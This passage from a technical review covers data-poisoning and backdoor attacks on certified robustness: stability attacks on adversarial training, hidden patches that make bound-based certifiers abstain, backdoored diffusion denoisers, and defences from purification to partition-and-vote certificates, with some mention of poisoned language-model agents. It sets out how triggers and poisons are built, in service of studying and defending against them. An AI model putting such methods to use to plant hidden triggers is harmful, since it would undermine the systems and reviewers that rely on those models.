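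Hypocritical perturbations also transferred well. Tao and colleagues computed them with a ResNet-18 and trained five other architectures on the perturbed data: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet-28-10. Accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack fell by 12–14 percentage points for each. The evidence of transfer is broader than for PACD, whose CIFAR-10 victim models were all ResNets of similar design.

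The attack weakens quickly when the victim also has clean data. Under the same 20-step attack, accuracy was 37.6% with a fully poisoned training set and 50.6% with a clean one. Mixtures fell in between:

| Clean share of the training set | Accuracy under attack, clean and poisoned images | Accuracy under attack, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.5% | 30.7% |
| 20% | 43.7% | 38.0% |
| 40% | 47.0% | 45.0% |
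| 60% | 49.2% | 47.2% |
| 80% | 50.6% | 49.8% |

In every row, the victim did better by keeping the poisoned images than by discarding them. When 80% of the training images were clean, the poison did no measurable harm. PACD leaves an even larger share of the training set clean, but it poisons every image in the target class, so the victim has no clean ship images to learn from.

A check for overfitting may miss a stability attack too. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between a model's worst-case loss on its training data and on new data from the same source. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) prove an upper bound on this gap that, unlike earlier bounds, depends on the data, for example on how much the training gradients vary between examples. They use it to explain why the gap shrinks under stability attacks, which make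 both the training data and new data with the same poison easier to fit robustly. A small gap is therefore not evidence of robustness on clean images.

### Making a certifier abstain

A deployed system can run a certifier on every input and accept only certified predictions. Otherwise it abstains and uses a fallback, such as a simpler model or a human reviewer. Lorenz and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the fallback by forcing the system to abstain, which is enough to disable it even if it never accepts a wrong answer.

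If a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains, the average cost of handling an input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

A person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify an image, so a small rise in the share of inputs sent to human review can overload the reviewers. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware. An attacker who hides a trigger in a popular code library could send thousands of harmless apps to manual review.

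Their certifiers calculate bounds instead of smoothing. The certifier considers all images within a small distance of the input and computes, layer by layer, limits on the values each unit in the network could take. It issues a certificate if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class. It uses no sampling, and the certificate holds with certainty.

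In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. The training loss has three parts. The first rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second rewards certifiable ones. The third applies only to images with the trigger, a white 4 × 4 patch in the top left corner:

L_backdoor = max(0, min over i ≠ y of (lower bound for y − upper bound for i))

This quantity is positive when the certifier can prove the correct class y and reaches zero as soon as a rival class overlaps with y.

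In the indirect attack, the victim trains the network and the attacker only adds images to the dataset, 1% as many as there are clean ones. Each added image carries the patch and a randomly drawn label. Because the patch doesn't predict any particular class, the network mostly learns to be unsure when the patch is present, and its scores end up too close together to certify. With ten classes, about nine in ten of the added labels are wrong, so this is not clean-label poisoning, and anyone who checked the labels would notice.

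On MNIST, the indirect attack had these effects on the share of digits certified against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel:

| Victim's training | Ordinary digits, before | Ordinary digits, after | Digits with the patch, before | Digits with the patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Provable (CROWN-IBP) | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

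CROWN-IBP trains the network on the certifier's own bounds, but the share of patched digits without a certificate still rose from 3% to 66%. If every input carried the patch, a human reviewer would have about 24 times as much work. DeepPoly, a different bound-based certifier, gave almost the same results on the poisoned models.

The abstract attributes a fall of up to 95 percentage points to 1% poisoned data, but that figure comes from the direct attack. In that experiment, Lorenz and colleagues also trained the model to classify patched digits correctly. It got 98.6% of them right but certified none against changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, whereas a clean model certified 94.8%. The largest fall from poisoned data in the main results is 77 points. A separate experiment on the amount of poison gives 3.5% instead of 15.6% for the first row of the table, a fall of about 85 points. The paper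 doesn't explain why the two results differ.

The direct attack left results on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, but the indirect attack sometimes reduced the share of them that could be certified. The share fell by up to six percentage points on MNIST and up to eight on German road signs, in one case from 18.7% to 11.0%, a loss of about two-fifths. A developer with a clean model for comparison might notice a drop that large.

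At a larger certified distance of 0.05 per pixel, the poisoned CROWN-IBP model still certified 93.6% of patched digits. But models trained this way classified only 8.8% of patched digits correctly on average, so most of those certificates were for wrong answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the training rewards stable predictions so strongly that the network learns to predict an arbitrary class consistently.

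*Position* (2025) discusses this problem in general. It argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and concludes that only a missing certificate is a reliable reason to act. But a backdoor like this one lets an attacker control when certificates are missing, so even a missing certificate can mislead defenders about which inputs are suspicious.

Lorenz and colleagues adapted three backdoor defences and found none that was adequate:

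- Fine-pruning removes units that are inactive on clean data, then retrains briefly. Removing 75% of the units in one layer raised the certified share of patched digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for ordinary digits.
- Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that sends every image to the same class. It found nothing unusual, because this backdoor has no target class.
- Trojan network detection looks for inputs that raise some class scores much more than a clean image does. The scores here all changed by similar amounts.

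Nobody appears to have tried this backdoor on randomized smoothing, though Lorenz and colleagues think a similar one would probably work. The trigger should still be detectable through the noise. On a black background, the patch changes 16 pixels by the full pixel range, so its signal-to-noise ratio at σ = 0.25 is 16, compared with 6.7 for the largest possible PACD change to a CIFAR-10 image.

It is less clear whether random labels would shrink the certified radius. Smoothing counts the predicted class for each noisy copy as one vote, regardless of the network's confidence. A network that gives "3" a probability of 11% and every other digit slightly less would still vote "3", and if it did so on nearly every noisy copy, the radius would be large. An attacker might need to make the votes disagree, which is closer to PACD's objective.

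### Backdoored denoisers

Training a good diffusion denoiser for denoised smoothing takes substantial resources, so Li and colleagues assume that the victim downloads one from an attacker. The attacker neither knows nor controls the classifier that the victim attaches to the denoiser.

DIFF2 uses a single trigger pattern r that covers the whole image. The attacker blends it into an image x with a small weight α:

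x_r = (1 − α)x + αr

The attacker first optimises a trigger pattern r so that the triggered image x_r fools a substitute classifier. A normal denoiser would remove most of this pattern along with the noise, so the attacker fine-tunes the denoiser on noisy copies of both clean and triggered images to restore the originals, including the trigger where present. The fine-tuned denoiser works almost normally on clean images, but it reconstructs the pattern in triggered ones and passes an adversarial example to the classifier.

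Li and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 test images with σ = 0.5:

| Dataset and radius | Normal denoiser, clean images | Normal denoiser, triggered images | Backdoored denoiser, clean images | Backdoored denoiser, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 48.3% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 28.8% | 27.4% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
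| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 17.3% | 16.6% | 15.4% | 4.7% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the gap between clean and triggered images is 51 points with the backdoored denoiser. It is less than two points with the normal denoiser, so the trigger has little effect without the backdoor.

The triggered results can't all be right for one classifier at one noise level. Any image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5, so certified accuracy cannot rise from 8.7% to 17.4% as the radius grows. Certification only compares the computed radius with a threshold. It doesn't perturb the image by the radius, so Li and colleagues' suggestion that a larger perturbation disrupts the trigger can't explain the rise. If 17.4% is correct, the figure at 0.5 must be at least as high, and the gap there is at most 42 points, which would still be a large effect.

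Li and colleagues found that α = 0.06 gives a good balance between the trigger's strength and visibility. At that setting, the trigger can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 3.3 in ℓ2 distance, much further than the radii in the table, so a certificate for the clean image may not cover the triggered one. The results also don't distinguish triggered images that lost their certificates from those certified for the wrong class, since both lower certified accuracy.

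### Whether poisoned data alone is enough

In all the certification experiments, the attacker supplied the finished denoiser. Li and colleagues also tried an attack in which the victim fine-tunes a normal denoiser on a dataset containing some triggered images. This is closer to PACD, because the attacker changes only data. The denoiser learns from unlabeled images, so there are no labels to check.

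They tested this version only on adversarial purification, in which the system adds noise to an input and removes it again before classifying the result once, with no certificate:

| Triggered share of the fine-tuning data | Triggered images misclassified | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 79.1% | 88.9% |

With a normal denoiser, 11.6% of triggered images were misclassified. Poisoned data alone can therefore plant the backdoor. Its effect on certified accuracy has not been measured but would plausibly be large. Certification uses a single denoising pass, and in a purification test on a ResNet-50 with an attacker-supplied denoiser, the backdoor worked at least as well with one pass (89% of triggered images misclassified) as with many (82%).

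In the purification tests, the attack's success also depended on how much of the image the trigger covered and on the classifier's architecture. When the trigger covered only a 16 × 16 corner of a CIFAR-10 image, the success rate fell from about 80% to about 10%. This fits the earlier point that noise hides local patterns more than widespread ones, although a strong enough local trigger, such as the white patch on MNIST, can still stand out. A trigger optimised on a ResNet-18 fooled other convolutional networks almost 80% of the time but a vision transformer only 35% of the time. Adding a transformer to the attacker's substitute classifiers raised the rate for the vision transformer to 57%.

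Li and colleagues also ran DIFF2 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, again for purification, and fooled a ResNet-50 on 74% of triggered images. DIFF2 needs less computation than PACD on large images because the attacker optimises one pattern for all images and then fine-tunes an existing denoiser.

One proposed test for a backdoored denoiser adds so much noise to clean images that almost nothing of them remains, uses the diffusion model to generate new images from the result, and classifies those. A backdoored model tends to generate images that contain the trigger, so the predictions cluster in the attacker's target class. The test separated normal from backdoored models well when the attacker had a target class, but the two groups overlapped for backdoors meant to cause any misclassification, the kind used in the certification experiments.

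### Work since 2024

No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to lower certified robustness through the training data. The closest recent work uses the same tools for other purposes. In *Authority Backdoor* (2025), a model's owner builds in a backdoor so that the model works properly only on inputs with a secret trigger and is of little use to a thief. In the first design, a thief could compute a pattern that restored the model's accuracy. The owner therefore trains the model with Gaussian noise, as for randomized smoothing, so that small changes to an input no longer restore it. The certified region protects the model's poor performance on unauthorised inputs.

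Certification research has also begun to address training-time and test-time changes together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates against backdoor attacks, which alter both the training data and the test input, and tests the certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

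## Defences and what their guarantees cover

Mehra and colleagues tested one defence against PACD: weight regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Earlier work had found that it can blunt poisoning attacks, though it comes with no guarantee. They poisoned the digit 8 in MNIST, trained victims from three random starting points, and certified them at σ = 0.5:

| Victim's training | Penalty | ACR, clean | ACR, poisoned | Fall |
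|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 57% |
| Gaussian augmentation | none | 1.48 | 0.73 | 51% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.01 | 1.29 | 0.58 | 55% |

Poisoning especially damaged models trained with neither noise nor a penalty. In models trained with Gaussian augmentation, adding the penalty lowered the clean ACR and left the proportional damage about the same.

A regularisation penalty of 0.1 cut the clean average certified radius (ACR) of the model trained with Gaussian augmentation from 1.48 to 0.85. That is a loss of 0.63, compared with the 0.75 lost when a model with no penalty was poisoned. Mehra and colleagues report that the attack stayed effective at all the penalty strengths they tried. Strong regularisation made models trained without noise hard to poison, but their accuracy on clean images of the targeted digit fell from 99% to 92%.

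The one-dimensional model suggests why the penalty has so little effect. The halfway rule for the threshold comes from the condition on the intercept b. A penalty on the slope w doesn't change that condition, so the poison moves the threshold just as far as before.

### Training with a larger budget

For adversarial training, Tao and colleagues prove that a victim can offset any poison of size ε by training against changes of size 2ε. Suppose the attacker moves a training image x to x + p, where p is no larger than ε. Any point within ε of x is then within 2ε of x + p, so a search of radius 2ε around the poisoned image covers everything that a search of radius ε around the clean image would have covered:

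max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 2ε of loss(x + p + δ) ≥ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ)

Summing this bound over the training set shows that a model's worst-case loss at ε on the original data is no higher than its worst-case loss at 2ε on the poisoned data. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, the model or how the attacker chose p.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach a low loss at 2ε, which is harder and may need more data. It also applies only to the original training images, so robustness on new images still depends on how well the model generalises. Finally, it assumes that the victim finds the worst change for each image, but adversarial training in practice uses a few gradient steps, which can miss it.

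A budget of 2ε may also be more than the victim needs. In Tao and colleagues' simple model, in which stability attacks strengthen many weak features, the necessary budget is ε + η, where η is the original strength of each weak feature. With the earlier values of ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the victim needs a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.4.

On CIFAR-10, they poisoned every training image by up to 8/255 and tried several budgets. The best for standard adversarial training was 14/255, or 1.75ε. These are the results when the test-time attacker can change each pixel value by 8/255:

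| Training data | Training budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

The larger budget restored robustness to about the clean model's level. Ordinary accuracy was eight percentage points lower than the poisoned model's, but only two points lower than the clean model's. Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, did about as well at their best budgets of 12/255 and 14/255, respectively.

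Data augmentation helped less. Blurring the training images with a Gaussian filter raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.4% to 40.1%, and adding random noise raised it only to 36.3%. The developer also has to find the right budget, which requires a full adversarial training run for each candidate and some clean images for comparing the results.

### Does the argument extend to smoothing?

Tao and colleagues don't discuss randomized smoothing, but their proof needs only a loss that depends on the image and a search over a region around that image. SmoothAdv has both, so the same inequality would hold if its search and its average over noise were exact.

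PACD can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.66 in ℓ2 distance, so a victim who wants the benefit of a search radius r would have to search out to r + 1.66. That is large compared with the radii smoothing can certify, which are at most 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The victim could instead search only the points reachable by changing each pixel value by up to 0.03 and then making an ℓ2 change of up to r. This region is smaller and still covers every point the proof needs, but some of its points are still r + 1.66 away.

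Gaussian augmentation and MACER don't search for a worst case, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A developer could get a weaker assurance by certifying the suspect training images. If an altered ship has a certified radius R greater than 1.66, the original ship, no more than 1.66 away, gets the same prediction with a certified radius of at least R − 1.66. With 100,000 noisy copies, R can't exceed about 1.9 at σ = 0.5 or 3.8 at σ = 1.0, so this works only at high noise levels. It also covers only the originals of the training images, not the test images on which PACD does its damage.

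### Purifying the training set

Hong and colleagues try to remove the poison without identifying which images are poisoned. They add Gaussian noise to every training image, remove the noise with a single pass through an off-the-shelf diffusion model, and train on the result. Since this happens before training, the developer can use any training method, including the three designed for smoothing.

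The tests covered seven clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, four aimed at single test images and three backdoors. Each attack altered at most 500 of the 50,000 training images, or 1%. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255, about twice PACD's limit, because attacks limited to 8/255 succeeded too rarely to give a useful test.

According to the abstract, purification cuts the attacks' success rates to 0–16% with a negligible loss of accuracy. This describes a victim who fine-tunes a pretrained network fairly well. Light purification (σ = 0.1) reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to zero, while accuracy went from 93.5% to 93.3%. For a victim who trains from scratch, as PACD's victims do, the accuracy cost is much higher:

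| Purification noise | Gradient matching succeeds | Accuracy | Sleeper Agent backdoor succeeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65% | 92.3% | 35% | 92.4% |
| σ = 0.1 | 9% | 86.5% | 17% | 86.1% |
| σ = 0.25 | 3% | 71.9% | 8% | 73.0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 9% | 46.0% | 9.5% | 47.0% |

The slight rise in the last row is probably due to the model's low accuracy rather than to the attacks becoming more effective again. At 46% accuracy, the model makes so many mistakes that some match what the attacker wanted by chance.

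Attacks with an ℓ2 limit instead of a per-pixel limit were harder to remove. At σ = 0.1, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. Both rates fell to 10–20% at σ = 0.25.

Starting from a network pretrained on other data recovers some of the lost accuracy. With such a network and σ = 0.25, accuracy was 79% instead of 72%, and gradient matching never succeeded.

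Hong and colleagues also compared purification at σ = 0.1 with other defences against gradient matching:

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Purification | 86.5% | 9% |
| Friendly noise (random noise plus precomputed noise that does little harm to accuracy) | 87.6% | 8% |
| Differentially private training | 76.0% | 4% |
| Run-off election (votes among 250 models) | 70.2% | 10% |
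| Adversarial training | 66.5% | 2% |

None of these experiments involves an attack on a whole class or measures certified radii. Purification might weaken PACD, because a normal diffusion denoiser removed most of the faint whole-image trigger in the DIFF2 experiments. But at σ = 0.1, PACD's largest possible change has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 17, so the noise alone wouldn't hide it. The outcome would depend on whether the altered ships differ from natural images in ways the denoiser corrects. If the poison mostly exaggerates features that real ships have, the denoiser may leave it in.

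Purification might reduce accuracy less in a system that uses denoised smoothing. Much of the accuracy loss probably comes from training on denoised images and testing on ordinary ones, but in denoised smoothing the classifier also receives denoised images at test time. A developer who fine-tunes the classifier on denoised training images is already purifying the data, even if they don't suspect poisoning.

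### Partition and vote

A certified poisoning defence proves, for each test image, that no attacker's change to the training data within some limit would alter the prediction. Whether such a proof could cover PACD depends on what the limit measures.

Partition-and-vote methods count altered examples. The developer splits the training set into separate shards, trains one model on each and returns the class with the most votes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain the guarantee. An altered example affects only one shard, and in the worst case that shard's vote switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The prediction therefore survives any k alterations if

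votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

An invisible change to an image counts as much as replacing the image completely. For PACD's 4,500 altered ship images, the gap would have to be at least 9,001 votes. The developer would therefore need at least 9,001 shards, with every vote going to the same class. Each shard would hold about five CIFAR-10 images, too few to include one from each of the ten classes.

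Dividing the data differently wouldn't help, because every model that learns what a ship looks like learns it from altered ships. If the developer put all the ships in a few shards, the models trained on the other shards would never see a ship and couldn't vote sensibly for that class.

The method is suited to defending against attackers who control a small part of a dataset. Ghitu and Wicker extend it to language models and certify an agent's tool calls against an attacker who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. They also certify a weaker property, that the attacker can't induce one particular harmful output. This can hold even when the attacker can change the output in other ways.

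### Smoothing over training sets

Randomized smoothing can also protect against changes to the training data if the noise goes into the training set instead of the test image. Hong and colleagues define a classifier that returns the most common prediction among many models, each trained on a different noisy copy of the dataset after denoising:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P[a model trained on a noisy, denoised copy of the dataset returns c for x]

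If a share p_A of the models agree, the prediction stays the same for any change to the dataset smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the formula for the ordinary certified radius, with distance measured between training sets instead of inputs.

Computing certificates for CIFAR-10 involved training 10,000 models, which took 1.7 days on one graphics card at 15 seconds per model. The models' accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise level σ.

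The size of an attack depends on how one combines the changes to individual images. Hong and colleagues define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the ℓ2 changes to the individual images. If each of the 4,500 altered ship images changed by the full 1.66, the total would be about 7,500. The smoothing proof uses the joint ℓ2 distance, which treats the dataset as one long list of pixel values. The same attack would then measure 1.66 × √4,500, or about 111.

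Both figures are far beyond what the method can certify. Even if all 10,000 models agree, sampling limits the radius to about 3.2σ at the usual error rate of 0.1%. At σ = 1.0, a radius of 3.2 covers three ship images perturbed to PACD's full budget by the joint measure, but only one by the sum. Covering all 4,500 ship images by the joint measure would require a σ of about 35, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

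The certificate doesn't cover the attacks in Hong and colleagues' own experiments if those attacks use their full per-pixel limit. Changing 500 images by 16/255 per value gives a joint distance of about 78. The low success rates after purification are therefore experimental results that the proof doesn't guarantee. The proof also applies to a vote among thousands of models, while most developers who purify their data would train only one.

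Hong and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between the attack strengths they can certify against and those at which attacks succeed. Attacks often fail at strengths where the method certifies nothing, so the proof is too conservative, the attacks are too weak, or both.

Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example, gives a related guarantee. According to Hong and colleagues, this guarantee holds only against an attacker who alters a single training image on CIFAR-10.

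### Following the poison through training

A third approach bounds the effect of poison on one ordinary training run. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep an interval for every weight in the network that contains every value the attacker could make that weight take. Each training step has four parts:

1. Bound the gradient that each unaltered example could produce, given that earlier poison may have put the weights anywhere in their intervals.
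2. Bound the gradient again, now also allowing the attacker to change the example by up to ε.
3. For each weight, assume that the attacker alters the n examples in the batch that can move it furthest.
4. Widen the weight's interval to match.

After training, the method computes bounds on the network's scores for a test image that hold for all weights in the intervals. It then compares the bounds for the different classes to check that no allowed poison could have changed the prediction. The certifiers that Lorenz and colleagues attacked also compare class bounds.

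This certificate limits how many images the attacker alters in each batch and how much each pixel can change, which are the relevant quantities for PACD. It can describe an attack that makes tiny changes to every ship image. Computing the certificate usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

The intervals grow quickly, partly because Step 3 chooses the worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set for the whole network. The bounds also weaken with depth, more training steps, and the usual loss for problems with more than two classes. PACD's victim models for CIFAR-10 are 20-layer networks trained for 100 epochs on ten classes.

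Sosnin and colleagues ran the experiment closest in scale to PACD, using retinal scans. They trained a small network to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out one rare kind of abnormality. They then fine-tuned only its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them of the rare kind and potentially poisoned. Once the attacker could change about 500 scans per batch by 0.02 per pixel, the network's guaranteed accuracy fell below its accuracy before fine-tuning. An attack like PACD would alter all 3,000 scans of the rare kind in each batch, by up to 0.03.

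The interval method also did no better than partition-and-vote in any setting compared on MNIST, where the attacker could only change labels. However, it needed only one model for that comparison, while partition-and-vote needed 3,000.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the removal and replacement of training examples and tightens the intervals with mixed-integer programming. It also describes two 2024 papers by Lorenz and coauthors that bound the effect of small changes to every training example, a threat model that includes PACD's.

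### Exact certification

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole problem into a single optimisation instead of loosely bounding each training step. Its variables represent the altered data, the weights after every step, and the predictions on the test set, with yes-or-no variables recording which examples the attacker alters. The solver searches for the most damaging poison while lowering an upper bound on the damage any poison could do. The answer is exact when the damage from the worst poison found equals that bound.

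The method solves the bilevel problem that PACD can only approximate using gradients, but only on very small problems. All experiments used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset with 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. If the solver runs out of time, its bound is still valid. Earlier interval methods certified 0% accuracy in the same settings.

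The proof also assumes a fixed starting point and data order. To apply it to Gaussian augmentation, the developer would have to fix the training noise too.

The four kinds of certificate compare with PACD's main CIFAR-10 attack as follows:

| Certificate | What it limits | What PACD would require |
|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | number of altered images | at least 9,001 shards in full agreement |
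| Smoothing over training sets | total change to the dataset | a radius of about 111, against at most about 3.2 at σ = 1.0 |
| Interval bounds | altered images per batch and change per pixel | useful bounds for a deep network with a tenth of each batch altered |
| Exact optimisation | number of altered images and change per pixel | a solution for 45,000 images and about 270,000 weights |

### The same prediction or the same radius

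Even a poisoning certificate that covered all 4,500 ships might not protect the certified radius, because it would guarantee only that poison can't change the prediction for a clean test image. In a smoothed classifier with two classes, the prediction stays the same as long as p_A stays above one half. Poison could therefore lower p_A from 0.99 to 0.51 without breaking the guarantee, but at σ = 0.25 this would reduce the certified radius from 0.58 to 0.006.

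To guarantee a radius r under poisoning, one needs a lower bound on p_A that holds for every training set D′ the attacker could produce:

p_A(x; D′) ≥ Φ(r/σ) for every allowed D′

Interval bounds on the trained weights could in principle give a certified radius that holds for any allowed poison. The developer would draw noisy copies of the test image as usual, count only those that receive the same class under every combination of weights in the intervals, and put that count into CERTIFY. Wide intervals would make the count low, however, and a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires that fewer than 23 of every 1,000 copies be excluded.

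Partition-and-vote can also cover both threats. Suppose the developer trains a separate smoothed classifier on each of S shards, and N of them certify the same class at radius r. A test-time change smaller than r can't alter those N votes, and k poisoned training images can alter at most k of them. If all the remaining shards vote for the same rival, the majority still holds when

2N − S > 2k

If the training data is split into 250 shards, and 200 of the models trained on them certify the same class within radius r, the combined prediction is safe against 74 altered training images and any test-time change smaller than r, apart from sampling error. Each model learns from only 1/250 of the data, so r would probably be small. An attack on a whole class would still alter more than 74 images, so the guarantee would not cover it.

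Certificates against backdoors, such as those derived from differential privacy in 2026, are joint guarantees of this kind. If the certificate covers any trigger up to size r, it also guarantees a test-time radius of r on clean images. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues explain how to add test-time changes to their exact method, but their experiments don't include such changes.

The retinal-scan experiment includes a joint test, in which the attacker can change pixels by the same amount during training and at test time. The test-time change was harder to certify. Even with clean training data, allowing a change of 0.009 per pixel at test time reduced the certified accuracy to below 50%. Sosnin and colleagues note that a tighter method for the test-time half of the calculation would give stronger guarantees.
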